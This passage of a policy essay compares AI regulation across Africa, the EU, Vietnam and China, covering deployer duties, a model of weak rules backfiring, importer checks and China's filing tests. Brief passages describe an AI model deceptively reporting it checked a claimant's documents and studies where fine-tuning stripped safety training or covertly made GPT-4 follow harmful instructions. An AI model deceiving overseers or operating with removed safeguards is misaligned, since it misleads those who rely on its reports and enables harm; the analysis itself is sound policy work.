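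The binding rules are in older, more general laws. Data protection acts place duties on the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For a bought system, the controller is usually the deployer. The duties apply wherever the model was trained and whether or not anyone calls the software AI.

| Country and law | Decisions covered | What the deployer owes |
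|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Data Protection Act 2019 | Solely automated decisions with legal or significant effects | Written notice of the decision. On request, reconsideration or a new decision that is not solely automated |
| Nigeria, Data Protection Act 2023 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Where the law permits such a decision, human intervention and a chance to comment and contest |
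| South Africa, Protection of Personal Information Act 2013 | Solely automated decisions that use a profile, such as of creditworthiness or performance at work, and have legal or substantial effects | Where a contract permits the decision, safeguards that can include a chance to respond and enough information about the underlying logic to do so |
| Rwanda, data protection law of 2021 | Solely automated decisions with legal or significant effects | No such decision unless an exception applies, such as consent |
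| Egypt, Personal Data Protection Law 2020 | No specific rule on automated decisions | General duties, including respect for a right to object to processing that conflicts with fundamental rights |

Suppose a lender in Nairobi uses an imported model to score loan applications and rejects one without any employee looking at it. The lender must tell the applicant in writing that the decision was automated. If the applicant then asks for a new decision, the lender can't excuse itself by saying it didn't train the model. A bank in Johannesburg that has to explain the logic behind a rejection needs some of that explanation from its supplier, so it has good reason to demand documentation before signing the contract. Duties on deployers can therefore put pressure on developers even when the law doesn't apply to those developers directly.

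These rules cover decisions about people, so a model that misdiagnoses a crop disease may fall outside them. They don't generally require a deployer to test for dangerous capabilities. The specific rules apply only to fully automated decisions, so an organisation may try to avoid them by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends.

### What regulators can enforce

Many African countries have relevant laws but little enforcement. Segun and colleagues count data protection laws in 36 of the continent's 54 countries and cybersecurity or cybercrime laws in 39. They describe data protection enforcement as a continuing problem that leaves room for abuses such as predatory lending. Akana and King'ori found few actions specific to AI, although data protection authorities in Senegal and Morocco had acted against uses of facial recognition. Those two cases are evidence that a regulator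 with the will and the staff can restrict an AI system without an AI law.

Segun and colleagues also tried to measure how much countries were doing about AI safety specifically. They used results on "safety, accuracy and reliability" for 41 African countries from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 138 countries. The index's researchers looked for government frameworks, government actions and work by non-state actors such as universities and charities. They found evidence of at least one of these in 11 countries (26.8%) and none in the other 30. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three.

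This is a low bar. Part of Kenya's evidence was a passage in its Digital Masterplan that called for a future plan to make AI systems safe. A country could also qualify through a charity's work, without any government involvement. So the 26.8% figure probably overstates the share of countries with working safeguards at the time. But the researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, too early to include South Africa's policy framework, the continental strategy or anything that followed it. The index is best read as a baseline from before most African governments had taken up the subject.

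Regulators also lack the means to examine the models. In 2025 no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. Segun and colleagues propose a continental one, which would need advanced computing power to run automated tests on frontier models. They also call for test sets in at least 25 African languages.

### Voluntary guidance and unenforced law

A government with few technical staff has good reasons to start with voluntary guidance. Detailed rules need people to write standards, certify systems and inspect deployers, and even the EU wasn't ready in time. Guidance costs little and is quick to revise. ASEAN followed its first guide with one on generative AI within about a year. Guidance also lets countries with very different legal systems use the same terms, which suits ASEAN's stated aim of balancing economic growth, innovation, safety and regional harmonisation. A strict law that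 nobody can administer may be worse than guidance, since honest firms pay to comply while others ignore it.

The main weakness of voluntary guidance is that the organisations most likely to follow it tend to need it least. For example, the four case studies in ASEAN's generative AI guide feature the Vietnamese company VinAI and its language model PhoGPT, a Thai consortium that builds language models, an internal programme at the consultancy Accenture, and a testing project from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. All of these organisations have considerable expertise in AI. None of the case studies covers a provincial hospital or small lender that bought a system and has no staff who could test it.

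But passing a law doesn't solve this problem if nobody enforces it, as African data protection shows. How much expertise a duty requires of the regulator probably matters more than whether the text is called a law or a guide. Kenya's rule on written notice requires little, because the regulator doesn't need to know anything about the model to check whether the lender sent the notice. The notice tells a rejected borrower that a machine made the decision, and the borrower can then complain. Checking whether a provider assessed a high-risk system properly is much harder. A state with a small regulator would probably get more from a few duties like Kenya's than from a full copy of the AI Act, although such duties only help people who know about them and are willing to complain.

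Vietnam is trying to make a broad law easier to comply with and enforce. The law promises small and medium-sized firms help with assessment costs, free template documents and self-assessment tools. Providers classify their own systems, and the authorities reserve periodic inspections for high-risk ones. They supervise medium-risk systems through reports, random checks or independent assessments, and look at low-risk ones mainly after an incident or complaint. This concentrates scarce inspectors on the most dangerous systems, but only if providers classify honestly, and a provider who labels a high-risk system as low-risk doesn't have to notify the ministry. The list of 46 systems should make such mislabelling easier to catch.

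### The case against copying Europe

The African Union's strategy recommends that governments consider global best practices, including the EU AI Act, while fitting their rules to national and continental frameworks. Some reasons not to copy the Act in full concern capacity, and others concern which harms a law is meant to prevent.

Segun and colleagues argue that global work on AI safety neglects African conditions. They warn that a technical focus may draw attention away from social and economic harms, to which the continent is more exposed. They list election manipulation, dependence on foreign companies, the loss of outsourced office jobs and electronic waste, among other harms. A European-style duty to follow the provider's instructions would do little about any of these. They also cite research on how credit scoring can entrench exclusion if it ignores the informal work and trade that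 many Africans live on. A lender could use such a system exactly as its European provider intended and still turn away creditworthy market traders.

The African Union wants AI to respect Ubuntu, an ethic it describes as placing the collective community above individuality. European-style rules on automated decisions, by contrast, give rights to individuals, who must each discover that a decision about them was automated and then object. If an imported model performs badly for everyone who speaks a certain language, a single complaint is unlikely to reveal the pattern. A law built around communities might let a group or its representatives demand an investigation.

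Copying European rules has a practical advantage for a small market. A foreign company that sells in Europe has to prepare documents for the AI Act anyway, and can give the same documents to a buyer in Kigali at almost no cost. If Rwanda required different ones, some companies might not sell there, and others would raise their prices. Governments can get some of the benefits of both copying and writing their own rules by accepting European documents on how a system works and adding requirements on how it performs locally. Rwanda would then accept the European documents for a credit model, but the lender would still have to show that the model works for Rwandan market traders.

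## Should safety duties fall on developers or deployers?

Rwanda can require its lenders to test an imported credit model on Rwandan market traders, but it can't make an American developer train the model differently. Rules for deployers and integrators make people safer only if those organisations can reduce the hazards.

### The case for deployer duties

The argument for regulating deployers has three premises:

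- The harm that an AI system does depends on how someone uses it.
- The deployer knows that use better than the developer does.
- The state can enforce rules against a local deployer but not against a foreign laboratory.

If all of this is true, the deployer is both the best-informed party and the only one the state can hold responsible.

Harm often depends on how a model is used. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, point out that concerns about a chatbot that screens patients may not apply to similar technology that checks grammar. But they add that some problems, such as stereotypes in a model's output, can appear across many uses. The premise that harm depends on use fits dangerous abilities even less well. If a model can carry out cyberattacks, the danger comes from anyone with access to it who wants to attack someone. Even a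 careless hospital that sorts CVs with the model doesn't create that danger, and a rule for hospitals doesn't affect the attacker.

Deployers usually know what they use a system for but may not know its hazards. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Laufer, Fast Company Middle East) gives the example of a company that adapts a general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes. The company can test the summaries on clinical cases, arrange human review and monitor errors, whereas the model's developer can't anticipate every clinical use. But the company can't easily identify weaknesses its product inherits from the model, and the clinic that buys the product knows even less.

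The premise about enforcement is only partly true. The EU and Vietnam place duties on foreign providers, but such rules work best on companies that want to sell in the country. A developer that publishes an open-weight model may have no office or customers there. The developer's home government has far more power over it. In June 2026, according to Laufer, the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from all users.

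A local regulator has power over deployers and integrators, but there are many of them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of the year. A small expert team could supervise the few companies that train frontier models, if it had jurisdiction over them, but it could not inspect thousands of integrators and all their customers.

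The argument therefore justifies making deployers responsible for what they decide, such as a cut-off score, but not for what they don't control, because a regulator's power over a deployer doesn't enable the deployer to change the model.

### Four conditions for a useful duty

A duty can reduce risk if whoever holds it meets four conditions:

1. They can see the hazard, either before it causes harm or soon enough to limit the harm.
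2. They can change the hazard, by removing it, reducing it or keeping the system away from people it would hurt.
3. They have a reason to act, such as a likely fine, a lawsuit, lost customers or professional pride.
4. Someone checks whether they have acted and can respond if they haven't.

The last two conditions overlap, because a fine gives little reason to act if nobody will ever impose it. They are still worth separating, since a hospital that sincerely wants to treat applicants fairly may overlook a problem for years if nobody checks its results.

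The Lisbon hospital whose cut-off score excludes nurses with Brazilian diplomas can see the pattern if it records where applicants trained, and it can change the score in a minute. But it has little reason to do so, because it notices no loss when it rejects a good nurse. A duty to review rejections could help, provided a regulator sometimes asks for the results.

Suppose the law also required the hospital to ensure that its model contained no knowledge of chemical weapons. The hospital has no chemists to test for it and no means of removing it, so a larger fine wouldn't help. The hospital could comply only by giving up general-purpose models, and the knowledge would remain available to everyone else who used them.

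A duty that fails one of the conditions can still serve another purpose. For instance, making a clinic pay for harm it couldn't have prevented compensates the patient, but it doesn't make future patients safer unless the clinic can switch to a better system.

### Hazards from training and hazards from use

Deployers can do most about hazards that arise in use and least about those that arise in training.

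| Hazard | Where it mainly arises | What a deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that helps with weapons or cyberattacks | Training | Control its own staff's access, but not remove the knowledge or stop other users |
| A tendency to deceive | Training | Check the model's work against other records and limit what it can do |
| Poor results for some groups or languages | Training data, fine-tuning or instructions | Measure the problem on its own cases, then adjust or replace the system |
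| A badly chosen cut-off score | Use | Change it |
| Staff who approve every recommendation | Use | Retrain staff, reduce their caseload or stop using the system |

Deception is especially hard for deployers to deal with because they judge a model mainly by its answers, and a deceptive model's answers are poor evidence. If an assistant falsely reports that it has checked a claimant's documents, a caseworker who opens the file can catch the error. Limiting what the assistant can access may also reduce the damage. But the tendency to deceive remains and may appear where nobody looks. Developers can't reliably remove the tendency either, but they can examine and retrain the model before anyone depends on it. An integrator that downloads an open-weight model could try the same, but few have the staff or computing power.

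Moonshot AI reduced the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error, but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

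No deployer could have done this. A hospital that downloads the model, for example, doesn't have the original training data and couldn't afford to retrain a model with around three trillion parameters. A filter on the hospital's own copy would restrict only the hospital's staff.

But Moonshot's measures reduced the hazard only modestly. The filtered model still scored higher than its predecessor, so the release gave the public a better hacking tool than Moonshot's last one. Someone could also fine-tune the model on hacking material to restore some of the lost skill. Even so, filtering out such material probably gives more lasting protection than training an open-weight model to refuse hacking requests, because a model trained to refuse still has the skill, and anyone who gets round its refusals can use it.

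The EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, in force since 2 December 2026, divides duties along similar lines. Under the amending regulation, a provider may not market a system intended to make such images. It also may not market one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Examples of safeguards in a recital include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

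A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images. An advertising agency may lawfully make product pictures with an image generator that lacks proper safeguards, and it doesn't break the ban if the generator accidentally produces a forbidden image. If the agency deliberately makes such an image, it breaks the ban even if it had to bypass good safeguards.

This division fits the four conditions well, because the agency fully controls its purpose but has no control over the training data. An integrator that sells an image app is in between. As the app's provider, it must have safeguards, and although it can't clean data that someone else has already used to train the model, it can block requests and filter images. The regulation requires only measures that are reasonable for the specific system.

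The division also has a gap. If the agency discovers that its generator readily undresses people in photographs, the ban gives it no reason to report the fault or change supplier, although it could do both. Deployers could easily carry out a narrow duty to report known faults, and the regulator could use their reports to decide which providers to investigate.

### How modifiers add risk

Integrators can also make a model more dangerous. Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, study "downstream developers", whom they define as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model that someone else developed. The definition includes those who build tools around a model but excludes those who use it unchanged.

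Those who modify a model can weaken its safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning removed safety training at low cost and largely preserved the model's abilities. In another study, researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 over an API so that it acted on harmful instructions. A third study found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could weaken safeguards by accident. The Warsaw firm might therefore fine-tune a model on old hiring decisions and unknowingly make it more likely to help with dangerous requests. A test of how well the tool sorted CVs wouldn't reveal the change.

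Modifiers can also make a model more capable. A study by Davidson and others, cited by Williams and colleagues, measured how much extra training computation it would take to match the gain from each of various techniques. Most of the techniques matched the gain from a more than fivefold increase in computation, and many matched a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The EU's one-third threshold could therefore miss modifications that greatly increase a model's abilities. The study used much older models than today's, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

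There is less evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the damage and news reports rarely mention whether anyone had modified the model. They think modified image models have plausibly contributed to sexual deepfakes.

They compare three policies, which governments can combine:

| Policy | Advantages | Disadvantages |
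|---|---|---|
| Regulate modifiers directly | The regulator can act against whoever made a dangerous change. Well-meaning firms learn what to do. | There are many firms to supervise, and small ones suffer most from the cost. Some can't see or repair faults in the original model. |
| Require developers to reduce the risks of modification | The regime stays small, and many developers already restrict or monitor fine-tuning. | Many measures are impractical for open-weight models. Developers may forbid useful changes or monitor customers too closely. |
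| Clarify liability law or issue voluntary guidance | Neither expands the regulatory regime, and courts can deal with harms that nobody foresaw. | Firms may ignore guidance. Injured people may struggle to prove fault, and case law develops slowly. |

If only developers have duties, a regulator may be unable to act against a modifier who makes a model dangerous. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the main company from doing. Williams and colleagues still expect duties on developers to be necessary. Developers generally have more resources, and they can investigate which modifications would be dangerous before they release a model. They can also leave a safety margin for later improvements. If they host the model, they can check who wants to fine-tune it and restrict what those customers do. By contrast, modifiers are too numerous and varied for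 one set of rules, and some know too little about the original model to judge what they have changed.

They recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both groups and including the risks of modification in any regulation of developers. Governments would then watch for harm from modified models and impose duties on some modifiers if guidance and developer duties proved insufficient. In their sketch, these duties would apply to a modifier of an already regulated model who knowingly and significantly changed its safeguards, or who had other reasons to think the modification might create an unacceptable risk. The modifier would have to register with the authorities and show that the risk was acceptable. This would spare most integrators, but it might miss those who weaken safeguards by accident, since they may have no reason to suspect a problem.

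The proposal assumes a government that can regulate developers, and Williams and colleagues wrote it with the EU and the UK in mind. Rwanda can issue guidance and regulate its own integrators, but it depends on other governments to regulate developers, which Williams and colleagues consider necessary.

### How weak rules can backfire

A rule for integrators might also lead developers to do less. Laufer and colleagues studied this possibility with a mathematical model, which Laufer says has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It has two kinds of firm, a developer of general-purpose AI and an integrator that adapts it for a particular market. They act in this order:

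1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the integrator or both.
2. The two firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer pays to bring the technology to some level of safety, or drops out.
4. The integrator pays to raise safety further, leaves it unchanged or drops out.
5. The firms divide the revenue from the finished product.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue rises in proportion to it. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last. Both firms maximise profit, know each other's costs and obey the floors. If *d* is the safety that the developer provides, *s* is the safety of the finished product, and the firms share revenue equally, their profits are:

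- developer: ½*s* − *d*²
- integrator: ½*s* − (*s* − *d*)²

Without regulation, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Both stop at 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50 and each firm earns about 0.19.

Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.40 for the integrator alone, which the product already exceeds. The developer knows that the integrator must reach 0.40 even if it starts from zero. If the developer invests nothing, it gets half of 0.40, or 0.20, at no cost. This is slightly more than it earned before, so it stops investing in safety. The integrator then has to provide the whole 0.40 itself, and its profit falls to 0.04. It stays in business, but the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

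The table applies the formulas from Laufer and colleagues to four possible rules, with revenue shared equally.

| Rule | Safety from developer | Safety from integrator | Total safety | Developer's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Integrator must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
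| Developer must reach 0.50 and integrator 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A weak rule here means a safety floor no higher than the level the firms would have reached anyway. In this example, a floor below 0.375 for the integrator changes nothing, while one between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety. A floor of 0.60 raises safety to 0.60 but leaves the integrator with no profit. The result is therefore an argument against weak rules for integrators, but a strict rule may drive them out of business.

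With floors for both firms, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. They wouldn't reach this outcome on their own, because once the developer had provided 0.50, the integrator would earn more by adding 0.25 than the 0.50 it had promised, and the developer would expect this. Regulation makes the promise credible. But weak floors for both firms can also backfire if they fall mainly on the integrator.

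The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that in the simple version, for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak floor for the integrator will backfire. The effect is larger when the developer takes a bigger share, which may often be the case when a small local firm depends on a frontier developer. In their revised version, firms can invest in performance as well as safety, and Laufer and colleagues find the same effect in a broad class of cases. A floor for the developer alone never backfires in that version.

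The model treats safety as one quantity that an integrator can always increase, so it can't represent dangerous knowledge that only the developer can remove. Adaptation also can't reduce safety in the model, although the fine-tuning experiments show that this happens. Laufer and colleagues leave that problem to later work. The model leaves out cheating and the possibility that a regulator has too few staff to catch it. Laufer says that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show whether audits, liability or taxes would work best.

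The size of the market matters too. A frontier developer sells in dozens of countries, so a Rwandan rule for Rwandan integrators would barely affect its profits and probably wouldn't change how it trains its models. The danger is greater in a market as large as the EU, or if many small countries adopt the same weak rule. The EU has partly guarded against it by also placing duties on developers of general-purpose models.

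### Whether buyers can press developers

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) advises policymakers to use constraints across the wider AI ecosystem to govern general-purpose AI. An importing country might use purchasing as one such constraint. A ministry that buys AI for every hospital in the country could refuse suppliers who won't provide documentation or fix faults, and write these demands into its contracts. If enough buyers did the same, developers would have to respond, even to customers in countries with no legal power over them.

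This works best when the hazard also makes the product worse. A model that misunderstands Kinyarwanda is less useful to a Rwandan hospital, so the hospital has good reason to complain and the developer gains a customer by improving it. But a model that can carry out cyberattacks may summarize the hospital's records just as well as one that can't, and the hospital usually loses nothing when someone else uses that model to attack a bank. Most buyers therefore have little reason to press developers to remove dangerous abilities. A government buying on behalf of its citizens might care more, but it would have to accept a higher price or a less capable model to protect people who are mostly outside its hospitals and often in other countries.

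To influence a developer, buyers must also be able to credibly threaten to go elsewhere, which is difficult when only a few companies offer the best models. They have even less influence over a developer whose model they download for free. Anthropic withdrew its two models in June because its home government ordered it to, and customers abroad lost access regardless of what their own governments wanted.

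Joint testing can help countries that couldn't test a model alone. Two government institutes, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI, evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, which the company launched on 16 July 2026 and planned to release with open weights by 27 July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They found that it performed significantly worse than the most recent frontier models with strong cyber skills. Their work shows that governments can assess a foreign developer's model without legal power over the developer. Smaller countries could pool their testers, perhaps through ASEAN's planned safety network, or use results that larger countries publish.

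But testing only helps governments to see a hazard. The British institute warned that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. A bad result can still lead to a safer model if it arrives before the weights are public and the developer has a reason to act on it. When Moonshot limited the hacking skills of K3.1 Pro in October, it said that it didn't want its open weights to extend the frontier of cyber capability. It may also have been responding to export controls that, according to Baptista, China had proposed a week earlier. These would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict AI tools that find software flaws.

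An importing country can't count on a developer's home government to act in this way. It can refuse to let a model into its hospitals and benefits offices, but that protects patients and claimants only from the model's errors, not from an attacker abroad who has downloaded the same model.

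## Checks before a foreign or third-party model enters the market

Before a high-risk AI system from abroad enters the EU market, the EU requires the importer to do part of the checking by reviewing the foreign provider's documents. In China, the internet regulator checks public generative AI services before release, and its officials test the services' output as well as reading the documents.

### What an EU importer checks

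Take the Lisbon company that brings in a Bangalore firm's CV sorter under the Bangalore name. Article 23 of the AI Act, in the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires the company to verify four things before it sells the system:

1. The Bangalore firm has carried out the right conformity assessment.
2. The firm has drawn up the technical documentation.
3. The system has a CE mark, instructions for use and an EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider states that the system meets the Act's requirements.
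4. The firm has appointed an authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to deal with regulators on its behalf.

The importer doesn't have to run the system. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. The importer therefore mostly confirms that the provider has done this assessment and documented the result.

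The importer must hold the system back if it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system breaks the Act, or that the system or its documents are fake. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the importer must warn the provider, the provider's representative and the authorities. If the Lisbon company tests the sorter on old applications and finds that it puts every Brazilian diploma last, that is probably reason enough to stop the sale. But a company that never tests the sorter won't discover this, so the rule gives importers a slight incentive not to test.

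Distributors, such as a reseller further down the chain, have lighter checks before the sale. The authorised representative has its own list.

| | Importer | Distributor | Authorised representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | The four points above | CE mark, declaration and instructions; the provider's and importer's contact details; the provider's quality management system | Declaration, technical documentation and conformity assessment |
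| When it suspects a breach | Holds the system back until the provider fixes it | Holds the system back; if it has already sold it, corrects, withdraws or recalls it, or makes sure someone else does | Ends its mandate and tells the authorities |
| Keeps for ten years | Declaration, instructions and any outside body's certificate | No set period | Provider's contact details, declaration, technical documentation and any certificate |

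After the sale, the distributor's duties are stricter than the importer's in one way. Article 23 doesn't require an importer to recall a system that turns out to be faulty, only to cooperate when the authorities act. This gap is odd because the importer usually deals directly with the foreign provider, while the distributor may not.

### When nobody imports the system

The importer's role comes from trade in physical goods, which someone has to bring into the country. If the Lisbon hospital subscribes to the CV sorter on the Bangalore firm's own website, the firm supplies it directly, so there is no importer to check it.

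"Placing on the market" means the first supply in the EU, so a Lisbon reseller that signs up the sorter's first European customers under the Bangalore firm's name is probably an importer. If the Bangalore firm was already selling to Europeans online, the reseller looks more like a distributor.

When there is no importer, the authorised representative is the main safeguard inside the EU. It holds more of the paperwork than an importer does, and regulators can demand documents and any logs the provider controls from it. But the provider chooses the representative and presumably pays it, so the representative has a conflict of interest when judging the provider's honesty.

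A firm that ignores the Act won't appoint a representative, and its customers may not notice. A public hospital should find out, because public authorities can't use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. The Act's deployer duties don't require a private hospital to check for a CE mark or a representative before it subscribes. If the Act added that duty, each check would take the hospital a few minutes, and the hospital is the only party in the EU certain to know about the deal.

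The gap is wider if the Bangalore firm keeps the system and only emails its rankings to Lisbon. The Act still covers the firm, but a foreign provider needs a representative only before making its system "available on the Union market", and a firm that sells only rankings arguably never does this. In that case, nobody in the EU would hold the system's documentation.

### Liability for defective software

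The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives importers more reason to check a model closely before it enters the market. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Each member state must write it into national law.

Liability under the directive is strict. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer, the authorised representative or both, as well as the manufacturer.

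Suppose a Lisbon company imports software that reads X-rays, and the software misses a patient's tumour because of a defect. The company may have to compensate the patient even if it checked every document and all of them were in order. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the software was defective if the company refuses or if the software doesn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. An importer who skips the AI Act's checks therefore risks losing a lawsuit as well as paying a fine.

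Updates are a particular risk for importers, who may be liable for a bad update from the foreign manufacturer that they never saw. A defendant can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but the directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software or updates under the manufacturer's control. A sensible importer would ask in its contract for advance notice of updates, a chance to test them and a promise to cover any damages.

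Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. They can't claim for discrimination or lost income alone, so the directive doesn't help the nurse whom the CV sorter wrongly rejects. It therefore gives importers of medical software a strong financial reason to test what they sell, but gives importers of hiring and credit tools hardly any.

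Buying directly over the internet also weakens the directive's protection. If a foreign manufacturer of physical goods has neither an importer nor a representative in the EU, the injured person can claim compensation from the company that stores and ships the goods. Cloud software involves no such company, so unless a distributor was involved, a patient might have to sue in Europe and then try to collect the money from the manufacturer in Bangalore.

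### How filing and registration work in China

China's entry check for public generative AI services is either a full filing or, for applications that directly call a filed model, the lighter registration. The city of Guangzhou has published a guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, which sets out the process:

1. The company contacts the internet office of its province and gets a form.
2. It prepares documents on the service, the algorithm, the training data and how it reviews content. It also supplies its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and set of test questions.
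3. It assesses the system itself, writes a safety assessment report and sets up test accounts.
4. It sends everything to the provincial office, which reads the documents and tests the system's safety. If the system fails, the company revises the papers or adjusts the model and applies again.
5. The provincial office passes successful applications to the national regulator, which repeats the document review and does its own technical review. A service that passes gets a filing number, and one that fails has to start again.

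The company must give officials two kinds of test account, one with its added content filters and one without. Officials can then compare what the public would see with what the model produces by itself, and tell whether safe output comes from the model or from the filters. European importers have no right to similar access.

Under the guide, registration requires the same material except the safety assessment report, and the local internet office decides. This saves work because officials test a model once instead of testing every product built on it. But a model that answered safely as a general chatbot may give bad advice after an integrator turns it into a medical one.

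A national standard in force since November 2025 supports both procedures and gives the numbers. According to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries and the company should update it weekly. The set of test questions should have at least 2,000, with monthly updates, and should cover 31 types of risk. The standard sets a minimum for each type, which gives these totals:

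| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination, such as by ethnicity, gender or age | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 | 100 |
| Harm to other people's rights, such as their health, privacy or reputation | 7 | 140 |
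| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130, and the company decides what the other 870 or more questions cover. At least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The standard applies this threshold to the model's direct output, before any filter, so a company can't pass by attaching a longer keyword list to a bad model. But a model could give a harmful answer to one question in ten and still pass, which is lenient for a service that gives medical information.

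The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss China. The model must refuse 95% of prompts meant to draw out politically sensitive or subversive content, according to Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report.

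On paper, the test is less political than its reputation suggests, because it guarantees more questions on discrimination than on any other group. It may be more political in practice. Euronews (2024) cites a 2024 *Financial Times* report that officials were testing models' answers on political topics and President Xi Jinping. One company failed the first round without learning why, and passed after guesswork and adjustment. A company that doesn't know which answers failed will probably make its model more cautious about all political topics.

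### Totals and the 2026 campaign

The number of approved services is growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025, and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for June. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest figures.

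| Total by | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations rose by 163 in the first half of 2026 and by 357 in the next four months. Enforcement probably contributed to the faster growth, though more companies may also be building on existing models. In April the regulator began a campaign against misuse of AI applications, including by companies that had failed to file or register. Huawei's app store added a check for filings and for labels on AI-generated content. Filings are easier to check because the Cyberspace Administration of China requires an application to display the name and number of the approved model it uses.

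The first phase of the campaign "dealt with" over 14,000 AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The total combines websites, apps and AI agents. Some may have been registered, because the campaign also targeted weak safety filters, the poisoning of training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. Some may have stayed on the market, because the Chinese word for "dealt with" (处置) can cover anything from a correction to a closure. There is no breakdown by offence or penalty. The total is more than six times the number of services and applications approved by October, but many of the agents may be small chatbots that users created on a platform.

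Enforcement has at least grown. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* reports that the first phase of an earlier campaign processed more than 3,500 AI products. The second phase of the 2026 campaign turned to harmful content such as fake disaster footage, impersonation and violent videos aimed at children. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), it dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps, and those that refused to correct their faults faced penalties ranging from warnings and fines to removal or closure.

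### Using a foreign model in China

If a Shanghai company wants to offer the public a study assistant built on an American model, it has to file the service itself unless someone has already filed that model. How hard this is depends on whether the model is hosted or downloaded.

If the American developer hosts the model, the Shanghai company needs the developer's help to describe the training data and to open an account without filters. The developer may not want to give Chinese officials that information or access. If the company downloads an open-weight model, it controls the filters and can fine-tune the model until it passes. But the standard also requires records of where the training data came from, and evidence that no source had more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content. Few developers of open-weight models publish enough to meet these requirements. CSET finds it unclear how enforceable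 the standard's stricter measures are, so a provincial office might accept less.

China's rules also apply to services offered to Chinese users from abroad. If a foreign service breaks the Interim Measures, the regulator must have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking access. The EU has no comparable routine for a foreign CV-sorting system whose provider has no EU representative. China's exemption for internal use also covers foreign models, although government offices have a separate rule on using filed models.

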